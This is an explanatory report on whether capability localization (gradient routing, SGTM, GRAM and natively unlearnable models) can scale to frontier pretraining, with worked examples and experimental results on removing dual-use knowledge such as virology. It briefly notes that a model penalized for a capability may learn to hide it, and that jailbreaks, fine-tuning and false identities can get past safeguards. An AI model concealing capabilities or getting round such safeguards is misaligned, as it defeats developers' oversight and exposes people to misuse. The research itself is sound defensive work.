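# Whether Training-Time Capability Localization Can Scale to Frontier Pretraining

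## What capability localization is and what scaling it would require

Capability localization trains a language model to store what it learns about a chosen subject in a designated set of its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The developer can later delete those parameters or switch them off, and the rest of the model keeps working. The technique is meant for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can be used to protect or to harm. So far it has been used only in research. The newest method, GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), has been tested in models of up to 5 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Anthropic, which helped develop GRAM, does not use it in any product.

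### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that predicts what comes next in a text. Pretraining is the first stage of building one, and it is very expensive for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day). The network works through a huge body of text, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss measures how wrong the prediction was, and is high when the token that actually followed had received a low probability. Training software then computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change with a small change in each parameter, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After billions of tokens, the network has learned grammar, facts and programming, because all of them help to predict text.

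This training procedure doesn't separate knowledge by subject. Training on a paper about viral proteins adjusts the same parameters as training on a court opinion or a recipe, so nobody can simply find the virology in the finished model and remove it. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) attributes the difficulty of removing anything from a finished model to this mixing.

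### The dual-use dilemma

Knowledge is dual-use when it can serve both good and bad ends. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the standard example of virology, which helps researchers create vaccines but could also help someone design a deadly pathogen.

Real requests can be hard to classify as legitimate or dangerous. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists had used its Claude models for work that could support biological weapons. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, one user wanted help with a grant application for experiments that would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Such work contributes to vaccines and treatments but could also produce a more dangerous virus. Another user spent several weeks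 planning studies of how bird flu adapts to mammals, which scientists need to understand whether they want to recognize a dangerous natural strain or make one. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic found about 35 research efforts of potential concern in 30 days of activity and could not be certain whether the people behind them meant harm.

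Leaving such knowledge in a model risks misuse, but removing it denies it to vaccine researchers as well as to people who would misuse it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), which introduced GRAM, calls this all-or-nothing choice the dual-use dilemma.

Companies currently manage dangerous capabilities mostly by training models to refuse harmful requests, running classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, and vetting the customers who get the strongest models. Refusal training and classifiers leave the knowledge in the model's parameters, so a jailbreak (a prompt crafted to get past the safeguards) can still reach it. They also hinder honest users. Scripps News reports that Anthropic's recent models restrict a wide range of dual-use biology questions. Vetting usually applies to whole accounts and whole models, so a customer gets either every capability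 or a model that is weaker across the board, as Roland and colleagues point out in the blog post accompanying their paper.

For open-weights models, which anyone can download and modify, the outside layers hardly count, since whoever has the parameters can strip the safeguards off.

### Taking the knowledge out of the parameters

The alternative is to control what the model knows. In work on this approach, the target data are the dual-use texts containing knowledge the developer wants to confine or remove, and the target domain is the subject they cover. General data is everything else in the training corpus. A capability profile is the set of target domains that a given version of the model keeps. A public version might keep none, while a version for a biosecurity laboratory might keep only virology.

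Data filtering is the most direct approach. The developer finds the target data and leaves them out of pretraining. Researchers treat this as the gold standard for removing a capability, provided that the labels are good. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the frontier developers who have increasingly adopted it. But each filtered training run produces only one capability profile, so a developer who wants five profiles has to pretrain five models, which nobody is likely to do at frontier prices.

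In post-hoc unlearning, the developer trains on everything, then updates the finished model until it no longer shows the unwanted capability. This takes comparatively little compute, but the capability tends to come back. Shilov and colleagues cite earlier findings that people have recovered supposedly erased knowledge by fine-tuning the model (a short round of extra training) on the forbidden subject, and in some cases by fine-tuning it on unrelated tasks or just rephrasing the question. Such unlearning seems mostly to suppress knowledge without removing it.

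Capability localization sits between the two. Suppose a developer adds a small block of extra parameters, a virology module, to each layer of the network. The model learns from general text in the usual way. When it trains on a virology paper, it uses both its general knowledge and the virology module to predict the text, but only the module is updated, so virology knowledge should accumulate there. GRAM's experiments relaxed this rule and let some virology text update the general parameters as well. The developer deletes the module (called ablation) for the public version and keeps it for a vetted laboratory, so a single training run produces both versions. Four modules, each either on or off, give sixteen possible profiles.

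The laboratory version is still no safer than the vetting of the customers who receive it. Business Standard reports that the request in the chikungunya case came through an intermediary platform that got around Anthropic's regional restrictions, and that the platform's operator returned with new identities after Anthropic banned the accounts. A removable module limits what an unauthorized customer can extract, but it doesn't protect against a customer who obtains authorization under a false name.

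Removal is also a matter of degree, and Roland and colleagues measure it with a compute ratio. They measure the tested model's loss on, say, virology text, find the point in training at which an ordinary model with access to all the data reached the same loss, and express that point as a fraction of the ordinary model's full run. A ratio of 1 means that the two models predict virology text equally well, and a ratio of 0.5 means that the tested model does as well as the ordinary one did halfway through training. Even a filtered model, which has never seen a virology paper, scores well above zero because general English and science help it predict virology text, so its score is the realistic benchmark for an ablated model. The ratio measures only text prediction, and Anthropic acknowledges that the GRAM evaluations do not cover performance on real tasks, which is what matters for a policy about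 weapons.

### From domain experts to removable modules

The idea of a removable part predates the concern with weapons. *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, August 2021) gave a language model a separate block of parameters, an "expert", for each of eight kinds of text, including medical papers, court opinions and Reddit comments. Its goals were efficiency and easy adaptation at least as much as safety, but it also showed that deleting an expert approximates a model that never trained on that kind of text. The design has no shared general block alongside the experts, so each expert must learn basic language separately. Roland and colleagues found that it performs poorly when one domain has far less text than the others. This is a problem for dangerous subjects, each of which supplied about 0.25% of the training text in GRAM's main experiment.

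Gradient routing followed in October 2024. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, kept a shared network and blocked selected gradients according to the label on the data, so that the developer decides which examples update which parameters. In their main test of removal, they deleted knowledge of forests and trees from a small, 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. Alex Turner, who supervised the work, explained in a talk that month that penalizing a model for a capability may only teach it to hide the capability. Of gradient routing, he said, "We let it happen, but we try to control where it happens" (Turner, 2024, *Gradient Routing*).

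In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues published Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), a stricter variant, and used it to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Ghosal and colleagues introduced natively unlearnable models in June 2026 to honor requests to remove copyrighted or personal material. They made each of about six million Wikipedia articles separately removable from a 1-billion-parameter model. In July 2026, AE Studio, an AI company, published GRAM in collaboration with Anthropic. GRAM again targeted a handful of broad dangerous domains, and was tested at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

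### Where adoption stands

In their blog post of July 8, 2026, Roland and colleagues call their research on GRAM preliminary and say that it has not reached Anthropic's production models. Anthropic says that the method is not in any of its Claude models, and "we're not sure it ever will be."

Roland and colleagues are cautious partly because they have not verified that the favorable trends continue at frontier scale. They also expect that using GRAM in production would take significant effort and add complexity that frontier developers may prefer to avoid. Finally, they do not know how the separation is affected by post-training, the later stage in which a developer turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. This gap matters a good deal because every commercial chatbot goes through post-training, and none of the GRAM results come from post-trained models.

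Interest has grown since, but there is no sign of deployment. AE Studio's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) lists the paper as a spotlight at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The latest developer statement on the method appears to be in a July 27, 2026 essay on open-weights models by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to a press release the following week (AE Studio, 2026), he wrote that there may be promising ways to make such models safer, "including recent research from AE Studio and Anthropic on modular training strategies". He did not commit Anthropic to using the method. Speaking for Anthropic, he called in the essay for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

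### Six premises

A developer who wanted to build capability localization into the pretraining of a frontier model would need six things to be true.

1. The isolation that researchers have measured in models of up to 5 billion parameters has to persist in models many times larger.
2. The cost has to be bearable, counting extra compute, lost general performance and engineering work.
3. Developers have to be able to label the target data well enough, in a corpus far too large for people to read.
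4. The dangerous capability has to be separable from wanted ones, so that deleting a virology module does not take ordinary medicine with it.
5. Removal has to hold against adversaries who try to train the capability back in or to coax it out of what remains.
6. Simpler safeguards, data filtering first among them, must be unable to do the same job as well for the same money.

The importance of each premise depends on how the model will be used. If a company plans to release one open-weights model with the dangerous subjects removed and doesn't need a fuller version, filtering would take one training run, the same as GRAM, so the fivefold saving that Roland and colleagues report for five profiles disappears. Resistance to adversaries matters most in this case, because an attacker has the parameters and can train them for as long as they like. By contrast, if a company serves many kinds of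 vetted customers from its own computers, the saving grows with every profile it offers, and it can refuse to let strangers fine-tune the model.

A failure of localization would not always favor filtering. If virology turns out to be inseparable from general biology, both methods fail, as Anthropic concedes. But localization may handle poor labels better. Cloud and colleagues found that once labeled examples have specialized a part of the network, unlabeled examples of the same kind tend to be absorbed there too, whereas every example a filter misses trains the general parameters. If that effect holds in large models, imperfect labeling could be the strongest reason to prefer localization, even for a developer who wants only one profile.

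## How training confines knowledge to removable parameters

In each training step, the network first makes a prediction, layer by layer, in the forward pass. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse, using the chain rule to compute the gradient of the loss for each parameter, and an optimizer uses these gradients to update the parameters. To localize knowledge of virology in particular parameters, a developer can choose which parameters take part in the forward pass on a virology paper, which ones may change afterwards, or both.

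Most of the removable parameters are in MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). Current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks, each with attention heads and an MLP. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and the MLP then works on each position separately. One matrix, the up-projection, maps the input to a large set of hidden units, a nonlinear function adjusts their values, and a second matrix, the down-projection, combines them into an output. Cloud and colleagues and Ghosal and colleagues both chose the MLP because earlier research had traced factual knowledge to it. Cloud and colleagues also tried attention heads, but deleting those badly damaged the model's general performance.

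### Blocking gradients by label

Gradient routing has a compact definition. The computational graph of a network is a diagram with a node for every intermediate quantity and an edge wherever one quantity feeds into another. To find how node v affects the loss L, ordinary training looks at every node u that v feeds, multiplies the effect of u on the loss by the effect of v on u, and adds up the products. Cloud and colleagues put an extra weight α on each edge, and the weight can differ from one training example to the next:

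routed ∂L/∂v = sum over u of α(v,u) × routed ∂L/∂u × ∂u/∂v

If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks the gradient on that edge, a value between 0 and 1 slows learning, and a negative value reverses the gradient, which moves the parameters behind the edge toward a higher loss. The forward pass doesn't change, so the whole network still helps predict a virology paper.

Nobody sets a separate weight for every edge and every example. In practice the developer picks a few layers and assigns one mask to target data and another to general data. The code relies on a stop-gradient operator, which passes a value forward unchanged but treats it as a constant in the backward pass. Each chosen layer's output becomes

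mask × output + (1 − mask) × stop-gradient(output)

The two terms always add up to the original output, so the prediction doesn't change. The gradient passes through where the mask is 1 and stops where it is 0.

### A worked example

Take a layer with one core unit and one virology unit, and leave out the nonlinear function. The layer has two inputs. The first is 1 for any English text, and the second is 1 for virology text and 0 for everything else. The core unit reads both inputs, with weights a and b. To keep the arithmetic short, the virology unit reads only the second, with weight c. The layer's prediction is the sum of the two units:

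prediction = a × first input + b × second input + c × second input

Suppose the right answer is 4 on general text and 9 on virology text, and all three weights start at 0. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient for each weight is the error (prediction minus right answer) times that weight's input. A training step updates a weight by subtracting a quarter of its gradient.

The general batch comes first, with inputs 1 and 0. The layer predicts 0, the error is −4, and a rises by 1. The weights b and c stay at 0 because their input is 0.

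The virology batch comes next, with inputs 1 and 1. The layer predicts 1, the error is −8, and all three weights have a gradient of −8. Ordinary training adds 2 to each weight. Gradient routing discards the gradients for a and b, so only c changes.

| | a | b | c | Prediction on virology | Same, with the virology unit deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the general batch | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
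| After the virology batch, ordinary training | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| After the virology batch, gradient routing | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Ablation returns the routed layer's prediction to 1, its value before any training on virology. It returns the ordinary layer's prediction only to 5, because training stored some of the virology in the core unit. Further training on general text won't fully undo this leakage, since that text has a 0 on the second input and never changes b. If training continued on both kinds of text, the routed layer would settle at a = 4 and c = 5. Ablation would then leave a prediction of 4 on virology, the same as that of a layer trained on filtered data.

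Routing also kept the layer from learning general knowledge from virology papers. Because a virology paper is also English prose, ordinary training moved *a* from 1 to 3, much closer to the right answer for general text. The routed layer's *a* stayed at 1.

The example simplifies by giving general text no signal at all on the virology input. In a real network, the features that serve one subject often serve another. Cloud and colleagues ran into this in their simplest experiment. A network compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructed them, with the digits 0 to 4 routed into one half of the 32 numbers and 5 to 9 into the other. A new decoder given only the second half reconstructed 5 to 9 well (an average pixel error of 0.08) and 0 to 4 badly (0.32). But this split depended on an added penalty that kept the 32 numbers small. When they trained a plain network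 on the digits 5 to 9 alone, with no routing and no penalty, a decoder could reconstruct 0 to 4 from its encoding just as well as the digits it had trained on. Routing controls where a network stores what it learns from an example, but neither routing nor data filtering controls what the network can do with things it learned elsewhere.

### Expand, Route, Ablate

For language models, Cloud and colleagues turned gradient routing into a three-step procedure. The developer first expands the network by adding new hidden units, with random starting weights, to the MLPs of selected layers. In the routing step, the model trains from scratch on all the data, but with a lower learning rate in the original units for selected words in the target texts. Finally, the developer ablates the new units and fine-tunes the model very briefly on general data to repair the damage from removing them.

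In the children's-stories experiment, stories about forests and trees made up a fifth of the training text. Cloud and colleagues routed word by word, giving each word a weight between −1 and 1 based on how common it was in forest stories compared with other stories. When the weight was negative, the original units unlearned the word while the new units learned it. To check that routing was responsible for the removal, they repeated the expansion, deletion and fine-tuning on a control model without routing, and found that deleting the added units had almost no effect on it.

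In a larger test, on a 700-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus", "RNA" and "pathogens", to 80 hidden units in each of the first eight layers. Ablating those units raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, but by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages. The removal looked selective only after they repaired the model with 32 steps of fine-tuning on web pages. When they then retrained it on two of the biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above on web pages. The biology increase was almost the same (0.17) when they left the 20 routed words out of the calculation, which is good evidence that the model had lost more than those words.

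General text was damaged probably because the network had come to depend on the removable units. General text had always passed through those units and trained them along with the rest of the network. The two later methods, SGTM and GRAM, each deal with this dependence during training.

### Selective GradienT Masking

In SGTM, Shilov and colleagues reserve some of the existing attention heads and MLP hidden units in every transformer block for the target domain. In a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in each block. All remaining parameters are general. Token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the network's input, normally count as general too, but in this experiment Spanish text could update them because so many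 of its tokens never occur in English.

The method uses a classifier to sort the training text into three classes: labeled target data, labeled general data, and unlabeled data. Text stays unlabeled when the classifier's confidence is low.

| Training text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled target | Whole network runs | Software zeroes the gradients of the general parameters | Removable only |
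| Labeled general | Software sets the removable parameters to zero | Ordinary | General only |
| Unlabeled | Whole network runs | Ordinary | All |

SGTM addresses the dependence problem through its treatment of labeled general text. On this text the network makes its predictions as if ablation had already happened, so it is regularly trained to work without the removable parameters. Apparently not all general text needs this treatment, since only a quarter of the English stories in the bilingual experiment carried the general label and the rest were unlabeled. Unlabeled text can update every parameter, so a Spanish story that the classifier misses can add knowledge of Spanish to the general parameters. How much ends up there depends on absorption.

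SGTM and the earlier method also mask different things. Expand, Route, Ablate masks activations, the values that hidden units take in the forward pass. Suppose a general hidden unit has the value h, which the down-projection multiplies by a weight w. A stop-gradient on h keeps the error from reaching the weights that produced h, so they don't change. It doesn't protect w, which comes after h in the calculation and whose gradient is the error at the output times h. Training on a virology paper can still change w, even though w is a general parameter. Activation masks also cut paths along which the error would have reached earlier layers, so the removable parameters in those layers learn from an incomplete gradient.

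SGTM calculates the complete gradient for every parameter, then discards the part that belongs to the general parameters. The removable parameters therefore get accurate gradients, and they are the only parameters inside the transformer blocks that labeled target text changes. Shilov and colleagues found that SGTM beat the older method, with lower loss on English and higher loss on Spanish, whatever share of the Spanish stories they left unlabeled. They adjusted the losses before comparing them, because an ablated model can get a very high loss on Spanish by giving Spanish words extremely low probabilities. SGTM's loss on English was still higher than that of a model trained on filtered data.

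### GRAM's modules

Roland and colleagues leave the ordinary MLP in place and put several small MLPs next to it, one for each target domain. The output of a layer is a sum over the modules that are switched on:

output = E₁(input) + m₂ × E₂(input) + … + m_N × E_N(input)

Here E₁ is the core MLP, which always runs. E₂ to E_N are the modules, and each m is a switch that is either 1 or 0. In GRAM, labels set the switches during training, and the developer sets them at deployment. Many large models use a superficially similar design called a mixture of experts, in which the network instead learns which expert should handle each token. In the 800-million-parameter GRAM model, the core MLP had 6,400 hidden units per layer and each of the four modules had 640, or 49 million parameters per module over 24 layers.

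On a batch of virology papers, the core MLP and the virology module run, and the other modules stay off. The virology module always updates. The general parameters, which include the core MLP, the attention heads and the embeddings, update only with a probability that Roland and colleagues call the auxiliary spread (p_as). On a batch of general text, the core always runs and updates. One randomly chosen module also runs and updates with a second probability, the core robustness (p_cr).

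Each module has its own optimizer, a practice adopted from SGTM. The standard optimizer, AdamW, keeps a running average of past gradients, so it can change a parameter even on a step where that parameter's gradient is zero. Separate optimizers let the software skip a module's update. But the software must also sum each module's gradients separately when it combines several small batches into one step, which makes the engineering harder.

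Sample texts from the smallest experiment illustrate what ablation does. The model had 26 million parameters and trained on Simple Stories, a collection of computer-written children's stories in 48 topic categories, four of which served as targets. Roland and colleagues gave it the opening of a story about a boy named Samuel, who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring noise. With the module for alien encounters switched on, he finds a small glowing alien in the yard. The story still makes sense when the module is ablated, but it no longer has an alien, and Samuel instead looks out of the window and sees tiny robots working in the fields.

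The 800-million-parameter model behaved similarly on technical text. In a few sentences that Roland and colleagues chose as illustrations, ablating a module made specialist words such as "latency" and "fission" harder to predict but hardly affected grammar or ordinary vocabulary. A developer can also turn a module down partway. When Roland and colleagues multiplied the virology module's output by a factor that they raised from 0 to 1, performance on virology climbed steadily to about the level of an ordinary model, while performance on general text stayed flat.

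### How much to share

The two probabilities control GRAM's main trade-offs. Roland and colleagues varied both in experiments on Simple Stories and scored each model by its compute ratio. This is the fraction of a full training run that a baseline trained on all the data needed to reach the same loss as the model.

The next table shows the effect of the auxiliary spread, with p_cr fixed at 0.5. The last column gives results for separately trained filtered models for comparison. For the bottom row, the testers fine-tuned each model on a small sample of the removed topic before measuring it.

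| Compute ratio on | p_as = 0 | p_as = 0.3 | p_as = 1 | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Kept target topics | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Removed target topics | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Removed topics after fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

Raising p_as improves performance on both the topics the developer wants to keep and those the developer wants to remove, which is the trade-off from the worked example. When target text is allowed to update the general parameters, they gain useful general knowledge from it, along with some of the target knowledge. At p_as = 1, the ratio on kept topics rises to 1.04, but the ratio on removed topics reaches 0.89, and a little fine-tuning raises it to 0.97, which is close to having removed nothing.

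The opposite extreme, p_as = 0, isn't obviously safer. At this setting, the ablated model does worse than a filtered model on removed topics such as alien encounters (0.69 against 0.78). The gap can hardly come from knowing less about these topics, since the filtered model never read about them. The ablated model also does worse on general stories, so part of its low score probably comes from a weaker core. Filtering is the useful comparison, and at p_as = 0.3 the ablated model scores within about 0.02 of the filtered models in every row.

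The core robustness setting, p_cr, determines how well the general parameters work as modules are switched on and off. At p_cr = 0, the modules never process general text during training. General performance is excellent with every module ablated (0.98) but falls to 0.87 when a module is on, because the module's output was never adjusted to general text. A biosecurity laboratory that switched on the virology module would therefore have a model that is worse at everything else. When p_cr is between 0.4 and 0.8, general performance is about 0.93 whether or not a module is on.

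At p_cr = 1, some module is always active during training, so the core is never trained alone. Ablating all the modules then lowers general performance to 0.79, the same dependence problem as in Expand, Route, Ablate. As p_cr rises, performance on kept topics also falls, from 1.05 to 0.92, because modules that also train on general text specialize less. Performance on removed topics falls slightly, from 0.77 to 0.71.

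Roland and colleagues recommend a p_as of 0.3 to 0.5 and a p_cr of 0.2 to 0.5. For the 800-million-parameter model with the real dual-use domains, they used a p_as of 0.5 and a p_cr of 0.2, but there is no published sweep at that size or above. A developer working at those sizes would have to assume that ranges tuned on a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories still hold.

The form of the module seems to matter less than the training rule. In a 100-million-parameter model, Roland and colleagues replaced the small MLPs with low-rank adapters, which are pairs of small matrices that adjust the output of an existing layer. They kept GRAM's training rule and got nearly the same results.

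### Why the core has to be shared

DEMix (Gururangan et al.) has a separate expert for each domain and no core MLP. It runs only the expert that matches the text, but all domains share the attention layers.

In the worked example, GRAM's virology unit has to learn only the 5 that separates virology from general text, because the core supplies the other 4. A DEMix expert has to learn the whole 9 from virology papers alone. That is tolerable when every domain is large. Gururangan and colleagues studied a few large domains and cautioned that many small ones might need clustering or a hierarchy of experts.

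When Roland and colleagues trained DEMix on Simple Stories, its compute ratio was 0.25 on general stories and 0.18 on the kept target topics, compared with 0.94 and 0.95 for GRAM. They attribute DEMix's low ratios to its lack of a core. This explains the results well for the experts trained on one topic each, but less well for the general expert, which reached only 0.25 despite training on 44 of the 48 categories. They also mention that DEMix makes all its experts the same size, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

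Cloud and colleagues distinguish localizing learning from localizing computation. DEMix does both, so an expert can't use knowledge stored in another expert, and both may have to learn the same thing. Gradient routing localizes only learning. The core and the module process the same text together, so neither has to learn what the other already does well. Absorption also depends on running them together, because a specialized module can only keep the core from learning virology from an unlabeled paper if the module is active when that paper appears in training.

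### A mask for every article

GRAM and DEMix both require a new set of parameters for each subject, which is practical for four subjects but not for six million Wikipedia articles. Ghosal and colleagues designed their natively unlearnable models (NULLs) to work at that scale.

The method divides the hidden units of every MLP into a backbone that always runs and a large pool of units called sinks. In the Wikipedia experiment, the backbone had 500 units and the pool had 8,000. Each article uses 100 sinks, chosen by a random-number generator seeded with the article's title. The same title always gives the same 100 sinks, so nobody has to store a mask for each article. Two articles share only 1.25 sinks on average, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. The only change to the code is one multiplication by the mask, which sets the other 7,900 sinks to zero.

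NULLs don't block any gradients, so every article updates the backbone as well as its own sinks. Ghosal and colleagues attribute the separation to interference, which keeps facts specific to one article mostly in its sinks. Suppose that one article mentions the birthplace of a minor painter. Each time the article comes up in training, it pushes the backbone toward this fact, but in between, millions of other articles push the same units in other directions. Each of the article's sinks is active for only one article in 80, so the fact survives there much better. Once the sinks predict the birthplace correctly, little error is left, so the backbone receives only weak updates toward the fact, and training on other text gradually erases what it had learned. Facts that many articles repeat do build up in the backbone.

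GRAM's sweep fits this account. At p_as = 1, GRAM doesn't block gradients either, yet kept topics still scored 0.15 higher than removed ones. Choosing which units run on which text evidently localizes some knowledge even without gradient blocking. This may also help explain why GRAM can let half of all virology batches update the core and still come close to filtering. The virology module learns from every batch, which leaves less error for the core to correct.

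Ghosal and colleagues measured removal with fill-in-the-blank questions about facts in the articles, comparing the probability of the right answer with that of plausible wrong ones. They tested the 1-billion-parameter model first with the article's own sinks switched on, then with those of the most similar other article instead. In the second test, facts found in only one article mostly disappeared, while facts shared between articles stayed. The results were close to those of a model retrained without the article. Two post-hoc unlearning methods did much worse, damaging shared facts about as fast as they erased the target.

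The number of sinks per article mainly affects how much the sinks can hold. In a smaller run on a quarter of Wikipedia, raising it from 50 to 250 greatly improved the model's recall of article-specific facts with the sinks on, but made no consistent difference with them off. When Ghosal and colleagues shrank the pool of sinks so that articles shared more of them, slightly more of the knowledge leaked into the backbone.

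The method keeps knowledge that many sources share, which helps when removing one copyrighted source but is a drawback when removing a dangerous capability. Practical knowledge of virology is repeated across thousands of papers, so if each paper were its own source, most of that knowledge would end up in the backbone. The developer would have to treat all of virology as one source. Ghosal and colleagues did something comparable with the seven Harry Potter books, which shared one set of sinks while 5,000 clusters of web text had their own. With the Harry Potter sinks off, the model's loss on the books matched that of a model not trained on them. However, the developer has to draw these boundaries before training, and the method cannot yet handle a removal request that cuts across them.

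Permanent deletion is also more complicated than with a module. The experiments removed an article by applying a different mask, which leaves the parameters in place, so anyone with the weights and the seeding code could apply the old mask again. Ghosal and colleagues note that a developer could permanently set the article's 100 sinks to zero. But each sink serves about 75,000 articles, so by simple arithmetic roughly 70% of the other articles would lose at least one of their own 100. Losing one sink may do little harm, but the harm would add up over many removals, and the experiments didn't measure this.

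Roland and colleagues describe the restriction on target gradients as the main difference between GRAM and NULLs, and say it is meant to improve isolation. Neither team ran the other's method, so nobody yet knows how much the restriction improves isolation.

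## Whether isolation holds as models grow

SGTM, GRAM and NULLs all separate knowledge well in the models their developers trained, but those models are much smaller than commercial ones. As models grow toward frontier scale, more of the target knowledge may end up in the core, so that ablation removes less than filtering would have. Researchers can test for this by comparing ablated and filtered models of the same size, at as many sizes as their compute allows.

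### Turning a loss into a compute ratio

Most of the evidence comes in the form of compute ratios. Roland and colleagues start from the baseline's learning curve L(s), which gives its loss on one domain after s training steps. The inverse, L⁻¹, takes a loss and returns the number of steps that the baseline needed to reach it. For a tested model M,

compute ratio = L⁻¹(loss of M) ÷ L⁻¹(final loss of the baseline)

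Suppose the baseline's loss on virology text is

L(s) = 1.8 + 2 × s^(−0.3)

and its run lasts 10,000 steps. At the end, s^(−0.3) is about 0.063, so the loss is about 1.926. Now take an ablated model with a loss of 1.95. Setting 1.8 + 2 × s^(−0.3) equal to 1.95 gives s^(−0.3) = 0.075, and so s ≈ 5,620. The ratio is 5,620 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.56.

The two losses differ by little more than 1%, but the baseline took the last 44% of its training run to improve by that much. Learning curves flatten, so a small difference in loss late in training represents a lot of compute. Raw losses alone would therefore make it look as if ablation had barely affected a model like this one.

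Roland and colleagues measure the baseline's loss about 100 times during training and fit a curve of the form A × (s + s₀)^(−α) to the points. Unlike the curve in the example, theirs has no floor, so every loss corresponds to some number of steps, and a model that beats the baseline gets a ratio above 1. If the curve had a floor of 1.8, it would never reach a loss of 1.79, and a model with that loss would have no ratio. Roland and colleagues also use the fitted curve to convert the baseline's final loss to steps, instead of using its actual step count, so that errors in the fit largely cancel.

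The choice of curve matters little for a model close to the baseline. A simple power law without a floor, matched to the example's final loss and slope, gives 0.54, compared with 0.56 from the original curve. The choice matters more for a model far behind the baseline. At a loss of 2.1, the two curves give about 0.06 and 0.01, so very low ratios are less reliable than mid-range ones.

### Leakage in small bilingual models

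Shilov and colleagues were the first to measure isolation across several model sizes, using SGTM and the English and Spanish children's stories. They trained models of 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters and left some of the Spanish unlabeled to see how much of it would reach the general parameters.

The SGTM paper compares ablated SGTM models with ordinary models trained on all the English plus varying amounts of Spanish. It defines leakage as the amount of Spanish an ordinary model would need to reach the ablated model's loss on Spanish, divided by the amount of unlabeled Spanish the SGTM model saw. One SGTM model saw 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens and, after ablation, predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000, so its leakage was about 0.7%. A filter that misses the same text has a leakage of 100% by definition.

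Larger models leaked less, whatever share of the Spanish was unlabeled. At 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when no more than 40% was unlabeled. The removable part of each block was the same at every model size, with 64 hidden units and one attention head. Those 64 units made up 1/8 of a block's hidden units in the smallest model and 1/32 in the largest.

The trend covers only an eightfold range of sizes, though, and Spanish is easy to isolate because many of its tokens never occur in English. To keep the comparison between sizes simple, Shilov and colleagues also left out a correction they made elsewhere for extremely low probabilities on Spanish words. True leakage may therefore be higher than they measured, and if this error grows with model size, it would explain some of the downward trend. They describe their experiments as proof of concept and caution against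 reading them as direct evidence about models with billions of parameters.

Shilov and colleagues report results for a more realistic subject, biology, at only one model size. After ablation, their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model predicted biology articles about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the compute. Two filtered models matched ordinary models trained with 4% or 5%. These percentages are not comparable with GRAM's ratios because they come from a curve fitted to the final losses of four ordinary models of different sizes, whereas GRAM's come from the progress of a single baseline during training.

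### Four topics, then twenty

In GRAM's 26-million-parameter experiment on Simple Stories, the four target topics were the first four in alphabetical order: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. Roland and colleagues compared five profiles of one GRAM model, one with no target topics and four with a single target topic each, with five models trained separately on filtered data. They ran the experiment with three random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data.

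With p_as at 0.3, GRAM scored 0.77 on removed topics and filtering scored 0.78, a difference well within the variation between seeds. Some topics were easier to remove than others. For stories about deadlines, the scores fell to 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering.

A developer might want many more than four modules, with separate ones for, say, bacterial toxins and virus transmission. Roland and colleagues therefore raised the number of target topics on Simple Stories from 4 to 20, while holding constant the total training budget and the target topics' combined 20% share of the tokens. General stories scored about 0.88 throughout, and kept topics scored about 0.90. Scores on removed topics rose from about 0.65 to 0.74, so the gap between keeping a topic and removing it narrowed from roughly 0.25 to 0.16. A little fine-tuning on the removed topics narrowed it further.

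They attribute the rise to the fixed 20% budget, since twenty topics share the text that four had before, leaving each module less to specialize on. If they are right, a developer can add modules freely as long as each has enough text. But the test can't show whether a module needs a certain share of the corpus or a certain number of tokens, because both fell together. The distinction matters for dangerous subjects, which can make up a smaller share of the corpus. Even with twenty modules, each story topic was 1% of the training text, four times the share of virology in GRAM's larger experiments.

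### Real dual-use text at 800 million parameters

The 800-million-parameter models were trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and 40 million tokens from each of four target domains. Three of these were virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, mostly research papers. The fourth was code in Lisp, a fairly rare programming language that stood in for a specialist or proprietary codebase.

A model that has never seen a virology paper might predict one badly just because it doesn't know the format of scientific papers, such as their section headings and citations. To control for this, Roland and colleagues included 160 million tokens of general scientific papers in the core data, converted from PDF with the same software as the virology papers. Any remaining gap should then reflect the virology content itself.

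Averaged over five profiles and three seeds, GRAM scored about the same as filtering on general text, the kept domains and the removed domains. Virology reached a ratio of about 0.98 with its module switched on. It did just as well with the other three modules also on, although the model had never run with all four on during training on labeled data. The claim that one run yields sixteen profiles needs this result, because sixteen is otherwise just the number of ways to switch four modules on or off.

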